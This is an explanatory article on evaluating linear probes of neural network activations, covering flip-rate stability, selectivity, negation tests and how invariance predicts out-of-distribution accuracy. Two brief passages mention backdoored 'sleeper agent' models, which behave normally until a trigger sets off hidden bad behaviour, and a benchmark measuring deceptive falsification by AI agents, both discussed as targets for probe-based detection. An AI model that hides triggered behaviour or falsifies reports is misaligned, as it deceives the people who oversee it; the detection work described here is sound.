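# Evaluating Linear Probes: Stability Under Data Augmentation, Selectivity, Control Tasks and Transfer

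## What a linear probe is and what can be asked of one

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input or output. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. Researchers have built probes for many properties, including parts of speech, sentiment, the truth of a statement and the harmfulness of a request. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent. Probes take little compute to train and run, but a good score can be hard to interpret, and much of the literature is about how to evaluate probes. One criterion is stability, meaning whether a probe keeps its answer when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as a paraphrase. Other criteria concern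 what the probe has learned, where else it works, and whether the network itself uses the information the probe detects.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear classifier, which they called a probe, to each layer of an image-recognition network. In ResNet-50, one such network, a probe on the raw image misclassified 99 per cent of validation images. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 per cent at the last block. A layer cannot add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, so deeper layers must be rearranging the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's score therefore measures how accessible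 a property is to a linear classifier at a given point in the network.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, written h. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, and anyone training a probe must choose which of them to use.

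Position matters because a token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. To probe for a property of a whole sentence, researchers usually use the last token. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 models, used the closing full stop. At the last word, the activations sometimes grouped by the word itself, so sentences ending in "China" were close together whether or not they were true. Another option is to score every token and average the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with several others.

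The best layer to probe depends on the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that probes could read the truth of simple factual statements from early or middle layers, but the truth of arithmetic statements only from much later ones.

### The score, and three ways to fit it

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a matching weight in w, adds up the products, and adds an offset b to get the score w·h + b. A score above zero means one answer (say, "true") and a score below zero means the other. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score gives an activation's position along it. This is why many papers use the term "truth direction" where others use "truth probe". The common fitting methods differ in how they choose w.

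Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and fits w and b to the training labels by minimising the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Every local minimum of this function is also a global minimum, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a worse one.

A difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. Its direction is w = μ₊ − μ₋, the average activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the offset to b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2, which places the boundary halfway between the two averages along w.

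Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the same difference for the spread of the data: w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. This direction has the largest ratio of spread between the classes to spread within them. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the class averages differed by 2 in both. Difference of means would give w = (2, 2). If the first number had a variance of 1 within each class, the second had a variance of 4, and the two were uncorrelated, LDA would give w = (2, 0.5), so the noisier number would get a quarter of the weight of the other.

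Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data, logistic regression and LDA find the same direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. But they argue for using the plain difference of means to find the direction along which a model represents truth. If another feature lies at an oblique angle to that direction, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference. This helps on data similar to the training set, but w no longer points along the truth direction. They therefore correct the difference of means for covariance only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data.

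There is also some evidence that difference of means depends less on the particular training sample than logistic regression does. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its data into halves by topic, fitted a direction to each half and compared the two. For English text in one model, the cosine similarity between the directions (1 means they are the same) was 0.858 for difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression. The paper did not search for the best layer for logistic regression, so the gap may somewhat overstate the advantage of difference of means.

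### A worked example: cities and countries

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset, called cities, from statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France." They took cities with more than 500,000 people and wrote one true and one false statement for each. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, because otherwise a probe could have improved its accuracy by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

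Poulis and colleagues ran 1,594 of these statements through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded each layer's activation at the full stop. They trained a logistic regression probe for each layer on 1,116 statements and kept the other 478 for testing. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one true and one false statement, in which the probe gives the true statement the higher score. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and two false statements the scores 0.5 and −1.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except −0.3 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. The offset b does not affect AUROC, because adding the same number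 to every score does not change the ranking. Accuracy does depend on the cut-off. This probe classifies three of the five statements correctly with a cut-off of 0, and four with a cut-off of 0.6.

From layer 4 onwards, the city probes reached a nearly perfect AUROC on the 478 held-out statements. These statements are in-distribution because they share their template and source with the training data. The result therefore shows decodability, meaning that a probe can predict held-out labels from the same distribution as its training data. Data from a different source, format or subject are out-of-distribution (OOD).

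### What a high score leaves open

Poulis and colleagues then tested the same probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0. They still separated true statements from false ones, but in reverse, ranking almost every false statement above almost every true one.

A probe that measured how strongly a city and a country are associated would behave this way. Paris and France are associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. The probability that a model assigns to the text follows a similar pattern. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-70B it correlated with truth at 0.85 on the plain city statements and at −0.63 on the negated ones. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reversal disappeared and the city probes worked on negated statements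 too. The in-distribution score was almost perfect from layer 4 onward, so it did not reflect the reversal or its disappearance.

Besides reading a correlated attribute, a probe may learn the task itself, with little help from what the model has computed. The city probe has 4,096 weights and 1,116 training examples, and a linear classifier with more weights than examples can nearly always fit its training labels, even arbitrary ones. Held-out data reveal this memorisation only if the test items are new. In a part-of-speech task, the same words appear in training and testing, so memorised answers raise accuracy in both. Selectivity addresses this problem by subtracting a probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe can also score well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that the randomly initialised layers of a digit-recognition network cut a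 probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent.

A classifier can sometimes predict the right answer from the text alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of several truth datasets, without using a language model. On the city statements they got 46 per cent right, no better than chance, so wording does not explain the success of the city probes. On statements of the form "x is larger than y", with the numbers spelled out, they got 99 per cent right. A probe with the same score on those statements would provide almost no evidence about the model. A text-only classifier is therefore often a better baseline than chance. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), on how models handle conflicting instructions, compared its best probe, which scored 0.97, with a classifier that used only surface features, and counted the 17-point difference as the probe's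 contribution.

A probe can also fail on data from a new source despite a high held-out score. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a probe for harmful requests that scored 98.8 out of 100 on data from its own source and 7.5 on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

Finally, the model may not use the information a probe recovers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training models on data in which some linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' activations. Evidence that a model causally uses a property must come from other methods, usually changing the activations and observing how the model's behavior changes.

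Low scores are ambiguous too, because a model may represent the information in a form that does not match the probe's labels. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Garg's linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were right 74 per cent of the time. Relabelling the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99 per cent.

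### Two purposes

How much these gaps matter depends on what the probe is for. Some researchers want to learn what a model represents, while others want a working detector, such as one that flags dangerous requests. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) similarly distinguishes ordinary classifiers, which have to do well on real-world data, from probes used in research, which measure how easily a property can be decoded.

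A probe does not show that a model represents a property if it detects a correlated attribute instead. If the city probe detects association, even a high score is not evidence that the model represents truth. A claim about representation therefore needs control tasks and edits that separate the property from its correlates, and a claim that the model relies on the property also needs causal tests. Simple probes are better for testing representation because a more powerful classifier may itself compute the property.

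A probe used as a detector can rely on a correlated attribute as long as the correlation holds wherever people use the probe. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the input sets off hidden bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a difference-of-means probe from little more than "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. It detected triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. They attributed this to triggered and ordinary activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. This separation helps detection, but it makes the probe's success weak evidence about what its direction means.

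A detector needs an acceptable error rate at a fixed threshold, on the kind of data it will be used on. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed to catch cyber-attack requests to Gemini, chose thresholds by a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on harmless traffic. All their test sets differed from the training data. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when the threshold is set to keep false alarms low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of falsification cases, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent.

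Neither purpose, then, can rest on a held-out AUROC alone. The main criteria in use each put a different question to a probe:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Decodability | How well does the probe predict held-out labels from the same distribution as its training data? |
| Stability (flip rate) | How often does the probe's answer change when the input changes but the correct label does not? |
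| Selectivity | How much better does the probe do on the real task than on one with arbitrary labels? |
| Dependence on prompts and labels | Would other reasonable prompts or labels have produced a different probe? |
| Nuisance sensitivity | How far does the score move when only some other attribute changes? |
| Transfer | How well does the probe work, unchanged, on another dataset? |
| Causal use | Does the model's own behaviour depend on the information that the probe reads? |

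## What a stability score measures, with a worked example

Stability is one of the easiest of these criteria to measure because it needs no labels. Researchers run a probe on a statement, run it again on a changed copy, and compare the outputs. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" and "Paris is a French city" are both true, so a truth probe should classify both as true. This rewording is a label-preserving augmentation, a change to the input that should leave the correct label unchanged. The flip rate, F, is the share of examples on which the probe's true-or-false classification changes after such an augmentation.

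### Counting flips and measuring movement

When each example has several paraphrases, researchers can count flips by question or by pair. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines both rates for models that answer questions about medical images. Suppose a question has four paraphrases and one of them changes the answer. The question-level rate counts the whole question as a flip, while the pair-level rate compares the original with each paraphrase and counts one flip in four. Adding paraphrases can raise but not lower the question-level rate. If each paraphrase had an independent 5 per cent chance of changing the answer, the question-level rate would be 18.5 per cent with four paraphrases and 40 per cent with ten.

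The choice affects the size of the number more than the ranking of models. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of chest X-ray questions, used a question-level rate. On 500 questions, this rate correlated at 0.94 with the share of all pairs of paraphrases that disagreed, and both measures ranked the models in the same order. The two measures give the same number when each example has one altered copy, as in the derivation below.

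A flip rate ignores any movement that stays on one side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0, a score that falls from 3.0 to 0.1 counts as stable, while one that falls from 0.1 to −0.1 counts as a flip. The continuous version of the measure divides the within-set variance by the between-set variance. The within-set variance is the variance of scores among the paraphrases of one statement, averaged over statements, and the between-set variance is the variance of the statements' mean scores. Suppose three versions of one statement score 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and three versions of another score −1.4, −1.0 and −0.6. The within-set variance is 0.067 and the between-set variance is 2.25, so the ratio is 0.03, which means the scores are very stable.

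Many papers report the same comparison as an intraclass correlation, which *Metric Match* (2026) describes as the extent to which the total variance comes from differences between groups. In its simplest form, it is the between-set variance divided by the sum of the two variances, which is 0.97 in this example. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses it to separate stable differences in score from noise, in a study that includes paraphrased descriptions. Real scores can be much noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), language models graded answers to 29 questions over repeated trials, and 44.7 per cent of the variance in the grades came from differences between grades for the same question.

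Multiplying all of a probe's weights by ten makes the average change in score ten times larger but leaves the variance ratio unchanged. A probe that gives every input the same score has a flip rate of zero, but its variance ratio is undefined because both variances are zero. A low ratio does not establish that a probe reads the right property. A probe that tracked a sentence's topic could also have a low ratio, because it would give similar scores to paraphrases and different scores to statements on different topics, whether or not they were true.

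### How flips and errors add up

To derive the exact relation between stability and accuracy, suppose the label is yes-or-no and each example has one augmented copy. The probe can be right on both versions, wrong on both, right only on the original, or right only on the copy. Both versions have the same label and only two answers are possible, so the probe's answer changes exactly when it is right on one version and wrong on the other.

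Call an example on which the probe is wrong both times a consistent error, and let B be the share of such examples. The error rate on the originals is B plus the share of examples that flip from wrong to right. The error rate on the copies is B plus the share that flip from right to wrong. Adding the two gives

error on originals + error on augmented copies = F + 2B.

Part of this relation appears in research on churn, the disagreement between two models' predictions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) derives similar bounds from the triangle inequality by treating the two sets of predictions and the true labels as three points and the error rates as distances. Here the two sets of predictions come from one probe on two wordings, and the sum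 of the errors exceeds the disagreement by 2B. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that the rate of joint errors is called the "double-fault" measure in work on combining classifiers.

The average error over the two versions is F/2 + B, so it is at least F/2. A probe that flips on 20 per cent of examples must therefore have an average error of at least 10 per cent, and we can calculate this minimum without labels. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives a more general bound for multiple-choice questions asked with the options in K different orders. If the model's choice changes on a question, at least one of its K answers must be wrong. The average error is therefore at least F/K, where F is the fraction of questions on which the choice changes.

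Second, the augmentation can change accuracy by at most F, because the change is the share of examples that flip from wrong to right minus the share that flip from right to wrong. These shares can cancel, so accuracy may stay level while many answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore reports separately how often each kind of flip occurs.

Third, the lower F is, the less it constrains the average error. B can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 − F, so the average error can lie anywhere from F/2 to 1 − F/2. The average error must be 50 per cent if the probe flips on every example, but it can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent if the probe never flips.

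### Three probes on the same statements

Suppose researchers test three probes on 1,000 statements, half of them true, and on one paraphrase of each. The first probe is fairly accurate, the second is much less accurate, and the third labels everything true.

| Probe | Errors on originals | Errors on paraphrases | Flips | Consistent errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 120 | 80 | 70 | 11% |
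| Weak | 300 | 300 | 10 | 295 | 30% |
| Constant | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50% |

The accurate probe makes 220 errors across the originals and paraphrases. Each of its 80 flips produces one error, and the other 140 errors come from 70 statements that it gets wrong in both versions. It makes 20 more errors on the paraphrases than on the originals, so 50 statements must have flipped from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The weak probe makes 600 errors, only 10 of them from flips. Five statements flip in each direction, so its accuracy does not change.

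The constant probe is the most stable, with a flip rate of 0 per cent, followed by the weak probe at 1 per cent and the accurate probe at 8 per cent. Ranking the probes by accuracy reverses this order. A researcher who chose by stability alone would pick the constant probe, which contains no information.

Multiplying the two error rates would badly underestimate the number of consistent errors. If the accurate probe's errors on originals and paraphrases were independent, it would misclassify both versions of 12 statements out of 1,000 (0.10 × 0.12), but it actually misclassifies both versions of 70. Paraphrases usually produce similar activations to the originals, so a probe that misclassifies one version will often misclassify the other. A majority vote over paraphrases therefore removes few of these errors.

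Language models can also behave almost like the constant probe. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays in their questions with a uniform grey image. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had a flip rate of 9.4 per cent on real images and gave the same answer to 85 per cent of questions when the grey image was substituted. The smaller MedGemma-4B had a higher flip rate, 18.2 per cent, but kept only 66.4 per cent of its answers after the substitution. Some of the larger model's stability may therefore come from answering without using the image.

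An intervention can also raise stability by making errors more consistent. Ok and colleagues tested a method that presents each multiple-choice question with its options in two opposite orders and picks the option with the highest product of probabilities. The number of questions on which the answer depended on the order fell by about a third. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

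Flips are still informative in practice. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy, so the more accurate models usually flipped less. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions with ten kinds of change to the input. Their counts imply an error rate of 5.8 per cent among highly consistent answers and 33.7 per cent among the rest. Yet 60 per cent of errors were among the highly consistent answers, because most answers were highly consistent. For 77.7 per cent of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Discarding the less consistent answers would lower the error rate by about a third but leave most of the errors in place.

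The correlation may also fail to hold within a narrower comparison. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared candidate prompts for one model on one task, and prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a medical model with an accuracy of 78.7 per cent that flipped on 74 per cent of its predictions. If the accuracy refers to the original wording, only 21.3 per cent of the predictions started out wrong, so more than half of all predictions were right at first and changed after a rewording.

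### Distance from the threshold

The flip rate depends on how far the scores are from the threshold and how far the augmentation moves them. Suppose an example's score is m above the threshold, and the augmentation adds Gaussian noise to the score with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The answer flips if the noise is below −m, which has probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. By symmetry, the same formula holds for a score m below the threshold.

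An example at m = 2σ has a 2.3 per cent chance of flipping, one at m = 0.5σ has a 31 per cent chance, and one on the threshold has a 50 per cent chance. The expected flip rate for a dataset is the average of these probabilities, so a few borderline examples can account for most of it. If 900 examples lie at 2σ and 100 at 0.5σ, we expect about 51 flips, about 31 of them from the 100 borderline examples.

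The formula does not include the correct label, so a false statement that scores far above the threshold is as stable as a true statement with the same score. Adding a very large offset b to any linear probe turns it into a constant probe with perfect stability, because every score moves far above the threshold. Every answer is then "true", and no realistic paraphrase can change it.

The noise depends on the probe's direction. If a paraphrase moves the activation by d, it moves the score by w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector. Two probes on the same layer can therefore have different values of σ for the same paraphrases. Training a probe to ignore paraphrase means looking for a direction along which paraphrases move the scores little compared with the scores' distances from the threshold.

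Studies of models' own answers fit this account. Ok and colleagues used the probability gap between a model's top two options to predict which answers would flip, with a median AUROC of 0.85. This worked even among questions the model got wrong in every order. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen*, the entropy of the model's answer, a measure of its uncertainty, predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.823. Keeping the 80 per cent of questions with the lowest entropy cut the flip rate from 12.1 to 5.7 per cent and the error rate from 8.6 to 3.3 per cent. Similarity between the original and the paraphrase predicted flips much less well. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured it with a separate language model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.966 for pairs that flipped and 0.969 for pairs that did not.

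Real augmentations can shift scores in a consistent direction, unlike noise with mean zero. If a change of style lowered every score by the same amount, many examples just above the threshold would flip from "true" to "false" and none would flip back. AUROC on the restyled statements would stay the same, and lowering the threshold by that amount would undo the flips. Reporting the average shift in score alongside the flip rate helps distinguish this case from random movement.

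### Paraphrases that change the meaning

All of these results assume that the augmentation preserves the label. When it does not, a flip may be correct. If 5 per cent of the supposed paraphrases reverse the truth of the statement, a perfect probe has a flip rate of 5 per cent, and a probe with a lower flip rate must be making mistakes. In general, if a share q of the paraphrases are faulty in this way, the measured flip rate can differ by up to q from the share of examples on which the probe is right on one version and wrong on the other.

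Automatic rewording can be very poor. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining a model's answers to many rewordings of a factual question would improve accuracy. They reworded questions by swapping in synonyms, translating them into another language and back, and deleting common words. One version of "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" was "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", and another was about "the goodly places". Accuracy improved for three of seven models. A fourth improved after they removed one type of question that was especially hard to reword and used GPT-3 to write better paraphrases.

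Sadanandan and Behzadan used a language model to check every paraphrase, and kept only those it classified as having the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. The check rejected 93.3 per cent of the paraphrases that used negation. A second model agreed with the first on 458 of 500 pairs, so some doubtful paraphrases probably remain.

Researchers can also test how much faulty paraphrases matter. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen* attributes only 10 of one model's 114 flips to rewordings that changed the clinical question or reversed its sense. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested truth probes on medical facts rewritten in several styles. AUROC was 0.095 lower on average on styles absent from training. The drop remained after the researchers removed wrong answers that the rewriting had distorted, and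 when a model from a different family did the rewriting, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain it.

### Changes that ought to flip the answer

Negation requires the opposite test. Exactly one of "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" is true, so a truth probe should always change its answer. If it gives the same answer to both, it is wrong about exactly one of them. The earlier derivation then applies with flips and non-flips exchanged, so the two error rates add up to N + 2B, where N is the share of pairs on which the answer does not change.

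This test detects faulty probes that pass the paraphrase test. The constant probe never changes its answer, so N is 100 per cent and its average error must be 50 per cent. A city probe that detected association instead of truth could be perfectly stable under paraphrase, but it would fail this test because it would accept both statements about Paris.

However, negation pairs also miss some errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If a probe classifies both as true, one answer must be wrong, and we can detect this without labels. But a probe that classifies the first as false and the second as true is just as consistent as a perfect probe, even though both its answers are wrong.

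Gorbett and colleagues measured how often this happens when probes on two models accept the same false claim. Contradictions exposed between 5 and 77 per cent of these shared errors, depending on the conditions. In the rest, at least one probe accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The probes were trained on both claims and their negations, which teaches them to give opposite answers and so leaves fewer contradictions to find. This kind of test is therefore weakest on probes that have already learned to be consistent about negation.

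### From one family of rewordings to another

Even good paraphrases differ in how often they change a model's answer. In *PSF-Med*, replacing a word with a synonym changed the answer in 6 to 8 per cent of cases, and restructuring the sentence changed it in 10 to 15 per cent. Changing how a question asked whether a condition was present, for example from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", changed the answer in 25 to 35 per cent. The same model would therefore look several times more stable if it were tested only with synonyms than if it were tested only with this last kind of change.

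The most direct evidence on whether stability carries over comes from *Invariant Atoms* by Ahtesham and Zhong (2026). They learned 256 directions in a model's activations that should respond to changes in meaning but not in wording, rather than training a truth probe. Their data contained 1,400 original sentences, each with about 24 paraphrases and 21 versions with a different meaning. The paraphrases came from eight families: formal, casual, question, technical, simplified, verbose, passive and imperative.

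Ahtesham and Zhong divide the squared movement along the learned directions after a change in meaning by the average squared movement after a paraphrase of the same sentence. A ratio above 1 means the directions respond more to meaning than to wording. They withheld two families of paraphrase at a time, learned the directions from the other six, and compared the ratio on the withheld families with the ratio on the training families.

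The result depended on which paraphrase families were withheld from training. For questions and passives, the ratio was 1.06 to 1.43 times its value on the training families, so the directions were at least as stable under these new paraphrases as under the familiar ones. The ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 times that value for casual and technical rewordings, and 0.60 to 0.69 times for simplified and verbose ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 3.01 to 1.88 when the simplified and verbose paraphrases were new. It stayed above 1 in all seven models and for every pair of withheld families, so some of the stability carried over in each case.

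The results also depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. Directions learned from a Mistral model's paraphrases did better on a Qwen model's paraphrases than on new ones from Mistral. When directions learned from Qwen's paraphrases were tested on Mistral's, the ratio fell to between 0.31 and 0.71 times its original value. These figures describe movement along a set of directions, so converting them into flip rates would require the threshold and the margins. They are still a reason to test a probe on whole families of rewordings left out of its training, and on paraphrases from more than one model.

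Other results suggest that a direction can fail on every augmentation family. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty direction with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on data like its training set, in each of five models. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions. Swapping words, restructuring sentences and translating them into another language and back all gave nearly the same result.

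## Whether stable classifiers generalise: evidence from image and text models

A low flip rate does not guarantee a low error rate, but classifiers that rarely change their answers might still tend to be more accurate on new data. Most of the evidence on this comes from whole networks that classify images or text.

### An augmentation score

A 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, asked entrants for a formula that uses a trained network and its data to score how well the network generalises. Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) describe the first runner-up entry in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. They reasoned that a network that has learned the right features of a cat should still answer "cat" after someone flips the photograph.

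Their score adds up a penalty for each altered training image:

penalty = |p − p′| if the predicted class stays the same, and λ if it changes.

Here p and p′ are the network's probabilities for that class before and after the change, and λ is a fixed penalty for each augmentation. In their best entry, λ was 6 for a horizontal flip, 12 for a flip combined with a saturation change, and 3 for a filter that leaves only the edges. If a network's confidence in "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after a horizontal flip, the penalty is 0.2, but if its answer changes to "dog", the penalty is 6.

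The competition scored entries by conditional mutual information, which here measures how much information the number gives about generalisation once the network's hyperparameters, such as depth and learning rate, are known. Without this condition, a formula could score well just by tracking depth. The best entry scored 41.8 on the public networks, 150 classifiers of small photographs and house numbers, but 10.6 on the private ones. All three entries that the paper lists lost about three quarters of their score. The entrants had chosen the penalties by trial, so they may have fitted them to the public networks, although the private tasks may also have been harder. The competition also dealt mainly with in-distribution generalisation, so its results provide little evidence about OOD data.

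### Effective invariance

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, turned to OOD images. Their measure, effective invariance, needs no labels:

EI = √(p × p′) if the predicted class stays the same, and 0 if it changes.

Here p and p′ are the probabilities of the predicted class on the original and on the altered copy. When the two predictions match, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.85, while probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.35. One version of the measure rotated the images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another converted them to greyscale. A classifier that always predicts the same class with full confidence would still get a perfect score.

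The study measured rotation and greyscale invariance in 150 networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Fifty of the networks had also been trained on large additional collections. The test sets were ImageNet's validation images and seven out-of-distribution sets, which included sketches, artworks and blurred photographs. Rotation invariance had a correlation of between 0.90 and 0.94 with accuracy, converted to log-odds, on every test set. For greyscale invariance, the correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. It was highest for artworks, where colours are often unusual, which suggests that stability predicts accuracy best when the augmentation resembles the difference between the training and test images.

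The ranking of networks was least reliable on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a standard network misclassified them. The rank correlation there was 0.78 for rotation and 0.70 for greyscale. Fourteen networks of one design, trained with heavy data augmentation, followed a linear trend on the validation images and the artworks but departed from it on ImageNet-A. Three networks of the same design trained on more photographs stayed close to the trend. Deng and colleagues also warn that networks built to be invariant to rotation may not fit the trend at all. The correlation may therefore fail for classifiers that were deliberately made stable.

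Deng and colleagues also tested consistency alone, which is one minus the flip rate. It tracked accuracy on the validation images, but on OOD images it did so less well than effective invariance. Average confidence alone did not correlate strongly with OOD accuracy. A standard distance between the two sets of class probabilities had a correlation with accuracy of −0.86 on the validation images (a negative sign is expected), but only −0.17 on the artworks. The strongest results in this study therefore come from effective invariance, which combines consistency with confidence, and they overstate how well a flip rate alone would predict accuracy.

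### Neighbourhood invariance

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, extended the idea to text. Their measure, now usually called neighbourhood invariance, is the share of altered copies that receive the most common answer:

μ(x) = max over j of p_j(x),

where p_j(x) is the share of the copies of input x that the classifier assigns to class j. If eight of ten copies of a review get four stars and two get five, μ is 0.8. Averaging μ over a test set gives the classifier's score.

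The evaluation covered 3,222 networks. The image networks came from the 2020 competition. The text networks predicted star ratings for Amazon reviews, or whether one sentence follows from another, and each was tested on product categories or genres absent from its training data. Some of the text networks were small convolutional networks trained from scratch, and others were versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The text augmentations included translating a sentence into another language and back, making simple word edits, and corrupting some words and having a language model reconstruct them.

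To test the measure, they fitted a straight line from μ to accuracy on some networks and used it to predict the accuracy of others. With reconstructed words, the line explained 97 per cent of the variance in RoBERTa's accuracy on reviews from new categories, with an average error of 1.3 percentage points. For the convolutional networks, it explained 66 per cent. On sentence pairs, it explained 93 per cent for RoBERTa and 58 per cent for the convolutional networks. Although μ can be computed without labelled data from the test domain, fitting the line required it.

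The share of variance explained depended heavily on the choice of augmentation. On images, a random mixture of standard changes explained 89 per cent of the variance, flipping and cropping 36 per cent, and erasing patches 30 per cent. On sentence pairs from clinical notes, the best augmentation explained 74 per cent for RoBERTa and 21 per cent for the convolutional networks. Replacing random words explained 89 per cent for RoBERTa on ordinary sentence pairs but only 3 per cent on the clinical ones.

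The correlation was also weaker when different architectures were compared. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.83 among RoBERTa models on reviews and 0.59 when the pool also included convolutional networks. On sentence pairs it fell from 0.73 to 0.30. To get a wide enough range of accuracies, Ng and colleagues trained many of the networks on partly random labels. By their account this also makes a network less stable, so some of the correlation, even where it is high, may come from the random labels.

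### How such predictors fare now

A larger comparison had less favourable results. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten predictors of out-of-distribution accuracy on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. They counted a predictor as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its scores and the models' true accuracies was above 0.7.

Neighbourhood invariance was effective on 15 of the 27 datasets for which they report it, all of them image datasets. On four, the correlation was negative, so the more stable models tended to be less accurate. A simpler predictor that uses only confidence was effective on 17 of the same 27. It finds a confidence threshold on labelled validation data, then estimates accuracy as the share of new examples above that threshold. The table gives the rank correlations for some of the datasets.

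| Dataset | What changes from training to testing | Neighbourhood invariance | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic style | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Digital corruption of the image | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | Images selected to be hard | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| FMoW | Time and region of satellite images | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| CelebA | Mix of hair colour and sex | 0.03 | 0.39 |
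| Camelyon17 | Source of tissue images | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | Demographics of X-ray patients | −0.79 | 0.05 |

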